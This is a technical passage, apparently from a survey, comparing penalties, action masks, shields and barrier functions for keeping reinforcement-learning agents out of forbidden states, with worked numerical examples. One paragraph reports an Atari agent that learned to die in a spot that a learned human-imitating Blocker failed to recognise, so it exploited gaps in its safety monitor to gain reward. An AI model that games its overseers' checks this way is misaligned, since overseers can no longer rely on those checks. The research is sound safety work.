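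Neither constraints nor penalties guarantee that an agent will behave as well in new situations as it did in training. A policy may satisfy a constraint on the training data and break it elsewhere, but Ramirez and colleagues reply that requirements enforced through penalties may not carry over any better.

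## What an agent can learn from a ban and from a penalty

A large enough penalty and an action mask can lead to the same optimal policy. *VAM* (2026), a paper on training language models to play chess, notes that as the penalty for a forbidden action grows to infinity, the optimal policy gives that action zero probability, just as a mask does. During training, though, the agent gets different information from each. It receives a penalty only after it has tried the forbidden action. A mask prevents it from trying the action, but the agent may then learn nothing about that action.

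### Waiting for the first accident

Suppose an agent starts with no knowledge of the two routes and judges each by the average reward it has earned there. The penalty is 400, slightly above the threshold of 390. Until its first accident, the agent sees an average of 10 on the short route and 6 on the long one, so it keeps taking the short route. On average, the first accident happens on the 100th trip, and a larger penalty doesn't make it happen sooner.

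If the first accident happens on trip n, the average falls to

(10(n − 1) − 400)/n

This is below 6 only when n is 102 or less. About 36% of the time, the first accident comes later than that, and the agent keeps behaving as before. With a penalty of 4,000, the first accident is almost always enough to change its behaviour.

A very large penalty can discourage much more than the forbidden act. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) trained agents to cross a grid, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava. Although about 94% of episodes had no lava, agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, mostly ended up not moving. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that these agents kept repeating the same mistakes and learned to avoid the penalties by staying still.

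The alternative, ShieldPPO, records each fatal combination of state and action in a table and never allows it again. The rewards were the same, but the agent could incur the loss only once for each mistake, and it quickly converged on the optimal policy. When ten agents shared one table, they reached it about ten times faster than with separate tables.

Such a table is useful only if the agent can return to exactly the same state, which practically never happens when the state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed. The table also has to contain the action that was actually the mistake, which may not be the last one before the crash. If a car is already too close to a wall to stop, the mistake was the earlier action that took it out of the viability kernel. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent finds out at once which action was the mistake. They suggest that in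 practice experts could work this out afterwards, as they do for aviation accidents.

### Forgetting a penalty

An agent that has learned to avoid an outcome may later start causing it again. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, defined one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, then took over.

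For comparison, other agents received a penalty but were not blocked. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return agents had achieved, so no later gain could make up for it. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, while the penalised agents never stopped causing them.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a blocked Pong agent still attempted the catastrophe in the long run. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

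| Still learning? | Choice of action | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Random | 0.012 |
| Yes | Most probable | 0.079 |
| No | Random | 0.003 |
| No | Most probable | 0 |

Continued learning made the attempts more frequent. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge while it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience includes hardly any visits there, and updates meant for other situations can change how it acts near the bottom. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A larger penalty would not solve this, because an agent that has forgotten the penalty has to incur it again to relearn it.

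A penalised agent may perform as well as a blocked one by the end of training but earn a much lower return along the way. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared the two in Catcher, a simple game like Pong, where moving the paddle too fast counted as the catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, both agents performed about equally well on average, but the penalised agent's total return over the whole period was around five times worse.

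A learned Blocker can fail to recognise a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, an agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise. Saunders and colleagues corrected errors in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

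The Blocker also needs examples of attempted catastrophes, and a careful agent produces few of them. In Pong it needed about 120. The new agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, the person had to watch for about four hours. An agent that already avoided the catastrophe would have attempted it about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

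### Why an agent cannot average an infinite cost

Many learning algorithms move an estimate part of the way towards each new result:

V ← V + η(r − V)

where V is the estimated value, r the latest reward and η the size of the step. If V is 10 and η is 0.1, an accident with a penalty of 400 lowers the estimate to 10 + 0.1 × (−410) = −31, and later safe trips raise it again. With an infinite cost, the estimate becomes minus infinity whatever the value of η, and no number of safe trips can raise it.

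The agent learns from that one accident that the forbidden state is possible, but not how probable it is. Suppose the long route has a one-in-a-million risk. After one accident on each route, both estimates are minus infinity, even if the agent has made a million safe trips on the long route and only 100 on the other. Before any accident, an infinite cost has no effect on the estimates.

An infinite cost also doesn't show how near the danger is. Consider a car that can no longer avoid a wall, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 100. The value of its state is −100 if it will crash on the next step, −90 if it will crash in two steps and −81 if it will crash in three. With an infinite cost, all three values are minus infinity. A neural network can learn the finite values and apply them to similar states the agent has not visited, but it cannot fit an infinite target.

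### What a mask leaves untaught

A policy network usually gives each action j a score, called a logit, and uses softmax to make the action's probability πⱼ proportional to the exponential of that score.

A mask replaces the score of each banned action with minus infinity or, in practice, a very large negative number such as −10⁸. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example in which banning one of three actions leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each.

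After the agent takes an action, a policy gradient algorithm changes every score in proportion to

A × (1 − πⱼ) for the action the agent took

A × (0 − πⱼ) for every other action

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) point out in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* that a masked action's gradient is practically zero, because the agent never takes the action and its probability is practically zero. Training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly more than it lowers the score of a banned one.

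For a car with three equally likely actions, the changes would be as follows.

| Training step | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating is masked, the car brakes, advantage +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| No mask, the car accelerates, advantage −20 | +6.7 | +6.7 | −13.3 |

The unmasked agent has learned a lot about accelerating, but it had to accelerate to learn this. The masked agent has learned only to prefer braking to holding its speed.

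This matters if anyone later removes the mask. For example, training might end with scores of 2 for braking, −2 for holding speed and 0 for accelerating, the last unchanged from its initial value. The car brakes 98% of the time with the mask on, but once the mask is removed, it accelerates 12% of the time in the state where the designer banned accelerating.

Huang and Ontañón (2020) made the standard early comparison of masks and penalties, using a strategy game, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They justified masking theoretically by showing that the masked policy still has a valid policy gradient, and they also tested agents with the mask removed after training. Masks became more important as the number of invalid actions grew. According to a summary by Lassoued and colleagues, penalties worked much worse with many actions and needed delicate tuning,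 while agents trained with a mask still depended on it.

When few actions are allowed, a penalised agent spends most of its early training learning which actions are forbidden, and has little experience of anything that earns a reward. For example, if only 4 of 200 actions are allowed, an untrained agent that chooses at random needs 50 attempts on average to find an allowed one.

### Penalties that spread to permitted actions

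A penalty can also make an agent avoid an action in states where that action is allowed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis et al., 2026) shows how this happens when one neural network chooses actions in many states.

The network turns each state s into a list of features φ(s), and an action's score is a weighted sum of those features, w · φ(s). Suppose a robot can open doors but spends most of its training in corridors without any. Each time it tries to open a door that isn't there, the algorithm changes the weights for "open" to lower that action's score in the corridor. The same weights determine the score of "open" in front of a real door, so if the two places have similar features, the score at the door falls too.

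For example, suppose each list of features has length 1 and the similarity φ(corridor) · φ(door) is 0.8. Training that lowers the score of "open" by 5 in the corridor also lowers it by 4 at the door. Since probabilities depend on the exponentials of scores, the odds of opening the door fall by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. A robot that would have opened the door half the time now opens it less than 2% of the time.

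The robot could correct the error by opening doors and earning rewards, but it has not yet reached a door and will seldom try to open one when it does. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this suppression can be exponential in states the agent has not visited. A mask prevents it because the banned action has no gradient in the corridor.

The same mechanism could make an agent too cautious around forbidden states. An agent that receives a large penalty after accelerating near a wall may accelerate less everywhere, even on an open road where accelerating is harmless, until it learns to tell the situations apart.

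### Giving masked actions a gradient

Designers can keep the mask and still train the neural network on the banned actions, for example by applying the mask when the agent acts but calculating the gradient from the network's probabilities before masking. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (Doherty, Beghelli and Toni, 2026) uses this method, called off-policy masking, to choose routes and frequencies for traffic in optical networks. With ordinary masking, training failed to converge on either of two large optical networks, and the agent blocked several times as many requests as a simple rule of thumb did.

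Off-policy masking gives a banned action a gradient, but not always in the right direction. In the car example, suppose the three actions have equal scores and accelerating is banned. If the car brakes with an advantage of +1, the score for accelerating falls by 1/3. If braking goes badly, with an advantage of −1, the score for accelerating rises by 1/3, although the car never accelerated. Over many updates, the network may drift towards banned actions. Doherty and colleagues found that the gap between the network's own policy and the masked one could then make training unstable.

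Their remedy includes an extra loss of

−log μ

where μ is the total probability that the unmasked network gives to permitted actions. If μ is 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and if μ is 0.99, it is 0.01. The agent does not have to try anything forbidden to receive this signal. They also reduce the weight of training steps where μ is low and ignore steps that leave almost no choice. Without the extra loss, training collapsed late on one network and did slightly worse on the other. The full method supported 3% to 4% more traffic than the rule of thumb.

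The loss −log μ equals the KL divergence from the masked policy to the unmasked one. As in the EM control methods, the divergence in this direction only weakly penalizes the last 1% of probability on masked actions, so the mask has to stay in place.

Lassoued and colleagues propose a different loss for scheduling jobs on factory machines, a constant λ times the total probability m of the banned actions. To compare the two, suppose the network lowers the scores of all banned actions together. The losses then fall at these rates:

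probability loss: λm(1 − m)

logarithmic loss: m

When the banned actions' total probability, m, is 0.95, the first rate is 0.0475λ and the second is 0.95. An untrained network with few permitted actions is in this situation, so the logarithmic loss should be the better one to start with. When m is small and λ is 1, the two rates are almost the same.

Lassoued and colleagues apply their loss only to bans worth learning. The order of operations in a job is a permanent rule, so a network can usefully learn it, but a machine breakdown is an outside event, and learning to avoid that machine would not help once someone has repaired it. They show that masking gives steadier training and higher rewards than letting the agent choose invalid actions, but they do not report a separate test of the new loss.

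An invalid action in these studies is usually harmless. Huang and Ontañón's example is walking into a wall, and in the unmasked runs of Lassoued and colleagues, the environment replaces an invalid choice with a random valid one. The agents can make such mistakes thousands of times, so the experiments measure wasted training, not the damage a real forbidden state would cause. The masks also come from known rules, whereas a designer who wants to keep a car inside its viability kernel seldom has a complete list of actions to ban.

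### Learning a yes-or-no safety function

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, have the agent learn that list from accidents. They argue that finding all the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because safety is a yes-or-no question. The agent receives a damage signal D after each step, which is 1 if there was an accident and 0 otherwise, and they add

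log(1 − D)

to its reward. This is 0 after a safe step and minus infinity after an accident. The agent has no need to average such a cost, since one accident is enough to prove that an action is unsafe.

When an agent chooses between routes, the rule is to stop using a route after its first accident. A route with accident risk p per trip lasts 1/p trips on average, so the agent gives up the short route, which has a 1-in-100 risk, after about 100 trips. It never gives up a perfectly safe route, but if the long route has a one-in-a-million risk, the agent will eventually give that up too and have no route left.

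Castellano and colleagues therefore also describe a test for agents that may accept a small risk. Suppose the designer wants to reject routes with a risk above 0.1% and keep those at 0.01% or less. The agent keeps a score for each route, adding log(0.001/0.0001) = 2.30 for each accident and subtracting about 0.0009 for each safe trip. It rejects a route when the score reaches log 100 = 4.61, which limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a good route to 1%. The short route almost always fails at its third accident, after about 300 trips. Over a million trips, the long route's score falls by about 900 for the safe trips and rises by 2.30 for the one expected accident, so the route is very unlikely to fail.

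When earlier actions affect later dangers, the agent learns a barrier function B(s, a). It is 0 while action a in state s is presumed safe, and minus infinity once the agent knows that no later choice can guarantee safety. All entries start at 0, and after each step the agent updates

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

Suppose the car is moving at speed 2 with a wall one cell ahead. Accelerating, holding speed and braking all cause a crash, and after one crash from each, all three entries are minus infinity. Later the car is at speed 3 with the wall three cells ahead. If it brakes, it moves two cells and arrives in the state it has already marked. The last term of the update is then minus infinity, so the agent marks braking from the speed-3 state as unsafe before the car crashes. *Assured RL* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, describes this as treating unavoidable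 future damage as immediate damage.

The agent thus works backwards from the forbidden states to the edge of the viability kernel. The total value of an action is its ordinary value plus the barrier B(s, a), so the agent can learn about safety separately from reward and reuse the barrier for a different task.

Castellano and colleagues prove a limit on how long this takes. If the algorithm can test any state and action it likes, the expected number of tests to find every unsafe pair is at most

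(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × log(N + 1)

where N is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its effects. With 1,000 pairs, a delay of 5 and a smallest probability of 1%, the limit is about 4.1 million tests. If the smallest probability is one in a million, it rises to 41 billion. The algorithm never tests a marked pair again, so the number of accidents cannot exceed the number of pairs.

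In a simulated test, a robot had to drive around an obstacle to a goal. With the learned barrier, it reached the goal on all 100 trips. An agent with a penalty of 100 for collisions reached it on 49 of 100 trips after 20,000 training episodes, and on the same number after 50,000. The test shows that an agent with a known barrier learns the task more reliably, which would be most valuable if many tasks share the same dangers. It is not evidence that the robot needed less experience overall, because the robot had already learned its barrier in two million earlier episodes.

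The barrier is as permanent as a belief with probability zero. If a faulty sensor registers one accident that never happened, the agent marks the action as unsafe, and no later evidence can reverse that. Like any infinite cost, the barrier also doesn't help the agent choose between actions outside the kernel.

### From tables to neural networks

A table of zeros and infinities cannot cover continuous states, and a network cannot fit an infinite target. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaces the barrier with a function b that is 1 for unsafe actions and 0 for safe ones. In deterministic systems, b contains the same information as the barrier, which equals log(1 − b). A network can learn b as an ordinary classification problem.

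The function satisfies

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

where i(s) is 1 if s is a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. An action is unsafe if the agent is already in a forbidden state, or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

Setting b to 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, because an action is unsafe if every action in the next state is unsafe. A network that wrongly labels too many actions unsafe could therefore end up labelling all of them unsafe. To prevent this, Castellano and colleagues give the network some known safe examples, such as a pendulum standing almost upright. They prove that every exact solution except the all-unsafe one describes a set of states in which the agent can stay safe for ever.

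Other methods avoid multiple solutions by discounting future danger. Castellano and colleagues compared their yes-or-no method with one that uses a discount factor of 0.9999 and learns from the agent's distance to the forbidden region. On the pendulum, which had to avoid falling past the horizontal, the yes-or-no method had fewer failures during training. Its final policy was almost perfectly safe and still tried a wide range of actions. The distance-based method was completely safe only with a cautious threshold, which ruled out many harmless actions. This was a small test on a simple, deterministic system, but it suggests that an agent can learn a strict ban without a graded warning, provided it has some reliable examples of safety.

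### Keeping a safety budget in the state

Castellano and colleagues (2021) also consider an agent that may have at most M accidents. They add the number of accidents it has left to the state and forbid any state where that number is negative. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same idea for costs of any size. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, updates it with the rule z′ = (z − c)/γ described earlier, and changes the reward according to whether any budget remains. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the agent meets the original constraint exactly when z never falls below zero.

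Sauté RL aims to keep within the budget on every run, not just on average. Choosing between the two routes by coin toss meets an average budget of 0.5%. But if an accident has a cost of 1 and the budget on every run is less than 1, the agent is not allowed to take the short route.

The remaining budget, z, is a useful warning when costs build up gradually. A robot that has used 90% of its allowance for wear can observe this and take more care. With a single forbidden state and a budget of zero, z stays at 0 until the agent enters that state and only then becomes negative, so it gives no more warning than an ordinary penalty.

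*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that Simmer, a successor to Sauté that varies the budget during training, improved safety while agents explored. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the Sauté approach to text generation, partly to avoid tuning a multiplier.

Two other methods return to banning actions, but base the ban on the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to decide which actions are still allowed, so an agent that has nearly run out may be denied an action it could take with plenty of budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a measure of safety to the state but leaves the reward unchanged. A shield restricts the agent's actions during and after training, which allows stricter guarantees than changing the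 reward. The agent can also observe in its state why it has fewer options.

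## Behaviour near the edge of the forbidden region

An infinite cost and a large enough finite penalty both keep an optimal agent inside the viability kernel, but neither gives it a reason to stay far from the edge. A car that gets more reward for arriving sooner will drive fast and brake at the last possible moment. At speed 5 it can stop if the wall is 11 cells ahead, and it gets no extra reward for being 100 cells away. If a sensor overstates the distance by one cell, the car hits the wall.

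Moving along the edge of the forbidden region is harmless if the agent's model is exact and the agent always takes the action it planned. Most agents in training don't meet the second condition, because they choose some actions at random to explore.

### Banning only the last step

A rule that bans only actions leading directly into a forbidden state lets the car accelerate when it is moving at speed 5 with 20 cells left. The table shows what happens even if the car then brakes fully.

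| Action | New speed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 6 | 14 |
| Brake | 5 | 9 |
| Brake | 4 | 5 |
| Brake | 3 | 2 |

The rule permits every one of these actions, including the first, which was the mistake. Four steps later, from the last row, even braking moves the car two cells and into the wall, so the rule bans all three actions. The car's next move then depends on how the software treats an empty list of permitted actions.

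The designer therefore has to extend the ban to every state outside the kernel. One way is to start with the set of forbidden states and add any state where every available action might lead into the set, repeating this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the kernel, and the agent may then take only actions that are certain to keep it there.

For the car, each pass increases the distance at which a crash is already unavoidable.

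| Speed | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The last column equals v(v − 1)/2, the braking distance at speed v, so the ban now reaches the edge of the kernel.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, called a shield, that builds such a ban automatically. The shield treats the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst move it can. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and blocks any action that might take the agent out of it.

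In their main example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may stop at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 6 more litres might arrive before the agent could close it again. The designer specified only the limits on the water level and the three-second rule, and the program calculated the 93-litre threshold by solving a game with 602 states.

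Such a shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the agent there. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same test to tasks in which the agent must also keep achieving goals. The shield must again block every action that leaves the winning region, because no strategy could satisfy the specification from outside it.

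The guarantee holds only if the shield's model includes everything the real environment can do. The shield also ignores probabilities, so it blocks an action even if it would fail only once in a billion tries. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the test by accepting a state if a backup controller can, with high probability, return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps.

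An agent with a learned model also does not know exactly where the edge is. Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and they judge each action by the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, this protects the agent from errors in the model, and the agent stays farther from the edge where it has little data. In their experiments, however, averaging over several models worked better, probably because judging by the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

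### SARSA and Q-learning on a cliff

A standard test called cliff walking shows how random actions change the best path. An agent crosses a grid whose bottom edge is a cliff, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes the action it considers best 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random.

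The test compares two learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. After each step, both move their estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent is on a square beside the cliff, where going right is worth −10, going up or left −12, and stepping off −110. Q-learning values the square at −10 because it assumes the agent will always take the best action from then on. SARSA's targets include the occasional random step, so they average about −12.6.

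Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, and SARSA learns a longer path farther away. The shortest path is better for an agent that never takes a random step, but during training the Q-learning agent keeps falling and collects less reward. On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping over the edge, so an agent that passes ten of these squares falls about 22% of the time. Moving one row away adds only two steps to the path. If the random steps gradually stop, both algorithms end up with the path along the edge.

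Replacing the penalty of 100 with another encoding changes the comparison.

| Encoding of the cliff | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | Follows the edge and sometimes falls | Takes a longer, safer path |
| Infinite cost | Follows the edge and sometimes falls | Eventually values every square at minus infinity |
| Mask on stepping off | Follows the edge and never falls | Follows the edge and never falls |

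With an infinite cost, Q-learning can still find a path because it uses the value of the best action in each square, so the action that leads off the cliff doesn't affect the result. SARSA includes that action in its average. Random steps could carry the agent over the cliff from any square, so every square's true value is minus infinity and the values don't distinguish safe paths from dangerous ones. The mask works for both algorithms because it also applies to random actions, but it would not be enough if wind could blow the agent off the edge.

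### Randomness in the optimal policy

An agent can stop exploring after training, but one that maximises reward plus entropy still chooses actions with some randomness at any temperature above zero (*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, 2024).

Suppose such an agent stands at the edge with two actions, and the forbidden one is worth 100 less than the safe one. At temperature 10, the probability of the forbidden action is

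exp(−100/10) / (1 + exp(−100/10)) = 0.000045

With a gap of 100 and a temperature of 10, the agent would enter the forbidden state four or five times on average in 100,000 visits to the edge. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduces the probability of entering on each visit to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Doubling the gap to 200 at temperature 10 reduces it to about two in a billion.

No finite penalty therefore reproduces a ban exactly for this agent. But for any delta above zero, a large enough penalty produces the delta-safe policy of Massiani and colleagues, which gives each action leading out of the kernel a probability of at most delta.

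The calculation for agents without randomness can be extended to show how large a penalty is enough. An agent that leaves the kernel might collect both the highest reward and the most entropy at every step. With n actions, the entropy is worth at most α log n per step, where α is the temperature. Staying must also be better by at least α log(1/delta), so that the exponential of the gap makes leaving rare enough. A sufficient penalty is

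C > [ (r_max − r_min + α log n)/(1 − γ) + α log(1/delta) ] / γ^H

where H is again the largest number of steps by which the agent can delay failure. The table applies this to the car with a top speed of 6, three actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Temperature | Most likely action stays in the kernel | Delta of one in a million | Delta of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
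| 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 35.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

The probability of an exit falls exponentially as the penalty rises, so making exits a million times rarer requires adding only a fixed amount to the penalty. Offsetting a higher temperature requires a larger increase.

The penalties in the first column are smaller because the most likely action is the one with the highest value. Once every action that stays in the kernel has a higher value than every action that leaves it, the most likely action is safe, even if the agent sometimes takes others. A designer can therefore train an agent with randomness and then have it always take its most likely action. If the solution is exact and the system is deterministic, the agent would then never leave the kernel.

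These results concern exact optimal policies. Thomas and colleagues prove their guarantee for an agent that always takes the best action, but their experiments use soft actor-critic, which keeps some randomness in its choice of actions and learns approximate values. The penalty made safety violations much rarer in their tests but did not eliminate them.

### Why bans push a random agent away from the edge

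Entropy has a second effect, which makes the agent safer. A state next to the forbidden region has fewer usable actions, so an agent rewarded for having many options tends to avoid it.

Suppose five safe squares lie in a row between two forbidden ones. At each step the agent can move left, stay or move right, but may not enter a forbidden square. There are nine possible sequences of two actions.

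| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted sequences of two actions | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Square 2 allows all three actions but fewer sequences of actions than square 3, because one of its moves leads to the edge. With no rewards and deterministic moves, the highest entropy the agent can achieve over several steps is the logarithm of the number of permitted sequences. The ban lowers this number even for squares that do not touch the forbidden region.

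If the agent gives distant choices the same weight as immediate ones, it moves inwards from square 2 42% of the time and outwards 21% of the time. In the long run it spends about 17% of its time in the two end squares. An agent that picks evenly among the permitted actions, without looking ahead, spends 31% of its time there.

Massiani and colleagues show the same effect on a grid. An agent that maximises only entropy moves away from squares next to the constraints. Its actions are also less random on squares two steps away, because some moves from there are less desirable. From one side of the grid, the agent heads for target squares where it can use every action forever. From the other side, it would have to pass close to the constraints to reach the targets, and its most likely actions lead into a corner instead. Its preference between the targets and the corner depends partly on the discount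 factor, since the benefit of the targets comes later.

When the task also has rewards, the agent takes more risks to collect them but still keeps some distance from the constraints. A higher temperature increases the distance and lowers the reward. The distance protects against unplanned actions in a way a ban alone doesn't, because an agent one step farther from the forbidden region can make one wrong move and still recover.

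Too high a temperature can stop the agent from doing its task at all. Massiani and colleagues warn that if the only path is risky, the agent's most likely actions may never complete it. For example, suppose a robot stands on a platform where it can use four actions freely. A reward of 10 is at the far end of a narrow ledge, which takes ten steps to cross and allows only one safe action at each step. Crossing gives up entropy worth

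10 × α × log 4 = 13.9α

Above a temperature of about 0.72, the lost entropy outweighs the reward, so the robot tends to stay where it is, safe but without earning the reward.

According to *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), maximising entropy gives policies that can withstand some changes in how the environment behaves. This guarantee applies when the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about, so adding entropy to the original reward does not ensure the same protection.

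### When entropy leads towards failure

Maximizing entropy can also lead an agent into states where failure is certain. Every action in such a state is equally bad, so the agent can maximize entropy by choosing at random, whereas a safe path that requires precise control allows much less entropy.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between a good state and a bad one. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can act precisely should choose the good state.

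For continuous actions, the entropy of an even choice is the logarithm of the width of the range. At temperature 1, ignoring the discount factor of 0.99, the two states are worth about

good: 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61

bad: −1 + log 2 = −0.31

The bad state has the higher value, so soft actor-critic learned to choose it. PPO, which maximised only reward, chose the good state.

The penalty for the certain failure is only 1, which is why the example seems to contradict the finding that entropy keeps agents away from danger. A penalty above about 1.3 in the bad state would reverse the choice, as would a temperature below about 0.87. Massiani and colleagues assume a penalty large enough to outweigh the entropy available outside the kernel. If a designer calculates the penalty for an agent without randomness and then raises the temperature, the penalty may no longer be large enough to keep the agent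 away from danger.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any continuous-action problem can make the policy that maximises reward plus entropy as bad as the worst original policy, while the policy that maximises only reward stays just as good. The possible damage therefore has no limit, but the added states need carefully chosen rewards, so the proof gives little evidence of how often such damage occurs.

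Their experiments give some evidence that it occurs. Soft actor-critic performed worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, PPO braked and steered back. Soft actor-critic steered farther away, towards states where, by its estimates, its choices would be more random.

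Zhang and colleagues tested whether entropy was the cause by training a second value estimate without it. The agent used this second estimate where the two differed greatly. This mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not propose the method for general use, because comparing the two estimates across all actions becomes impractical in large problems.

### Costs that rise before the edge

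A designer who wants the agent to keep its distance can also put that into the objective directly, with a cost that grows as the agent approaches the edge. Suppose a robot chooses its distance x from a cliff and loses a reward of 1 for every metre. With a penalty only for falling, it moves as close as it can. A logarithmic barrier changes its objective to

−x + (1/t) log x

where t is a positive number that the designer chooses. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so the robot never chooses the edge. It stops at x = 1/t, which is 1 metre for t = 1 and 10 centimetres for t = 10. The larger t is, the more closely the barrier resembles an infinite cost that applies only at the edge.

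Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, apply this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. Their barrier measures how much of a budget the agent has left unused, rather than its distance from a forbidden state. For an expected cost J and a budget b, they add

(1/t) log(b − J)

to the agent's objective. To apply it to the two routes, let the budget be a 0.5% risk, and let the agent take the short route with probability q. It then maximises

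6 + 3.9q + (1/t) log(0.005 − 0.01q)

| t | Risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.244% | 6.95 |
| 20 | 0.487% | 7.90 |
| 50 | 0.495% | 7.93 |
| No barrier, exact limit | 0.5% | 7.95 |

With a fixed penalty of 390, every mixture of the two routes was equally good for the agent, but with the barrier, one mixture is best. At that mixture, the barrier's slope is exactly 390, so it acts like a penalty that adjusts itself to the right size. The agent loses 1/t in average reward, which matches the general bound of m/t for m constraints that Liu and colleagues prove.

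They find that a larger t can bring higher reward and higher cost but slower learning. According to *CSPO*, a larger t also makes the gradients steeper near the limit. The agent then has less warning before the barrier rises, and a badly sized training step is more likely to overshoot.

In three simulated robot tasks, their algorithm earned more reward at lower cost than constrained policy optimization, an earlier method that tended to stop improving once it met the constraint. In another test, a rover had to cross a grid with holes while keeping its risk of falling in below a limit. The algorithm met the limit and earned a high reward.

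With barriers of this kind, the policy approaches the limit from inside. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses this property to keep the agent within its limits while it learns, if the agent starts with a policy that already satisfies them. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, raises its multiplier only after the agent has exceeded a limit.

A logarithmic barrier on the risk cannot express a complete ban. With a budget of zero, even a perfectly safe policy gives log 0, so every policy's objective is either minus infinity or undefined. The proof by Liu and colleagues therefore requires a policy strictly inside the limit. Their barrier also does not keep the agent physically far from danger. A car that always stops one cell short of the wall has an expected crash cost of zero, so it uses none of the budget.

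### Control barrier functions

Control theorists use a different kind of barrier, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it with a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every moment, the controller has to choose an action for which

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

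where κ is a positive number. (The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of κh.) Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and must not fall at all.

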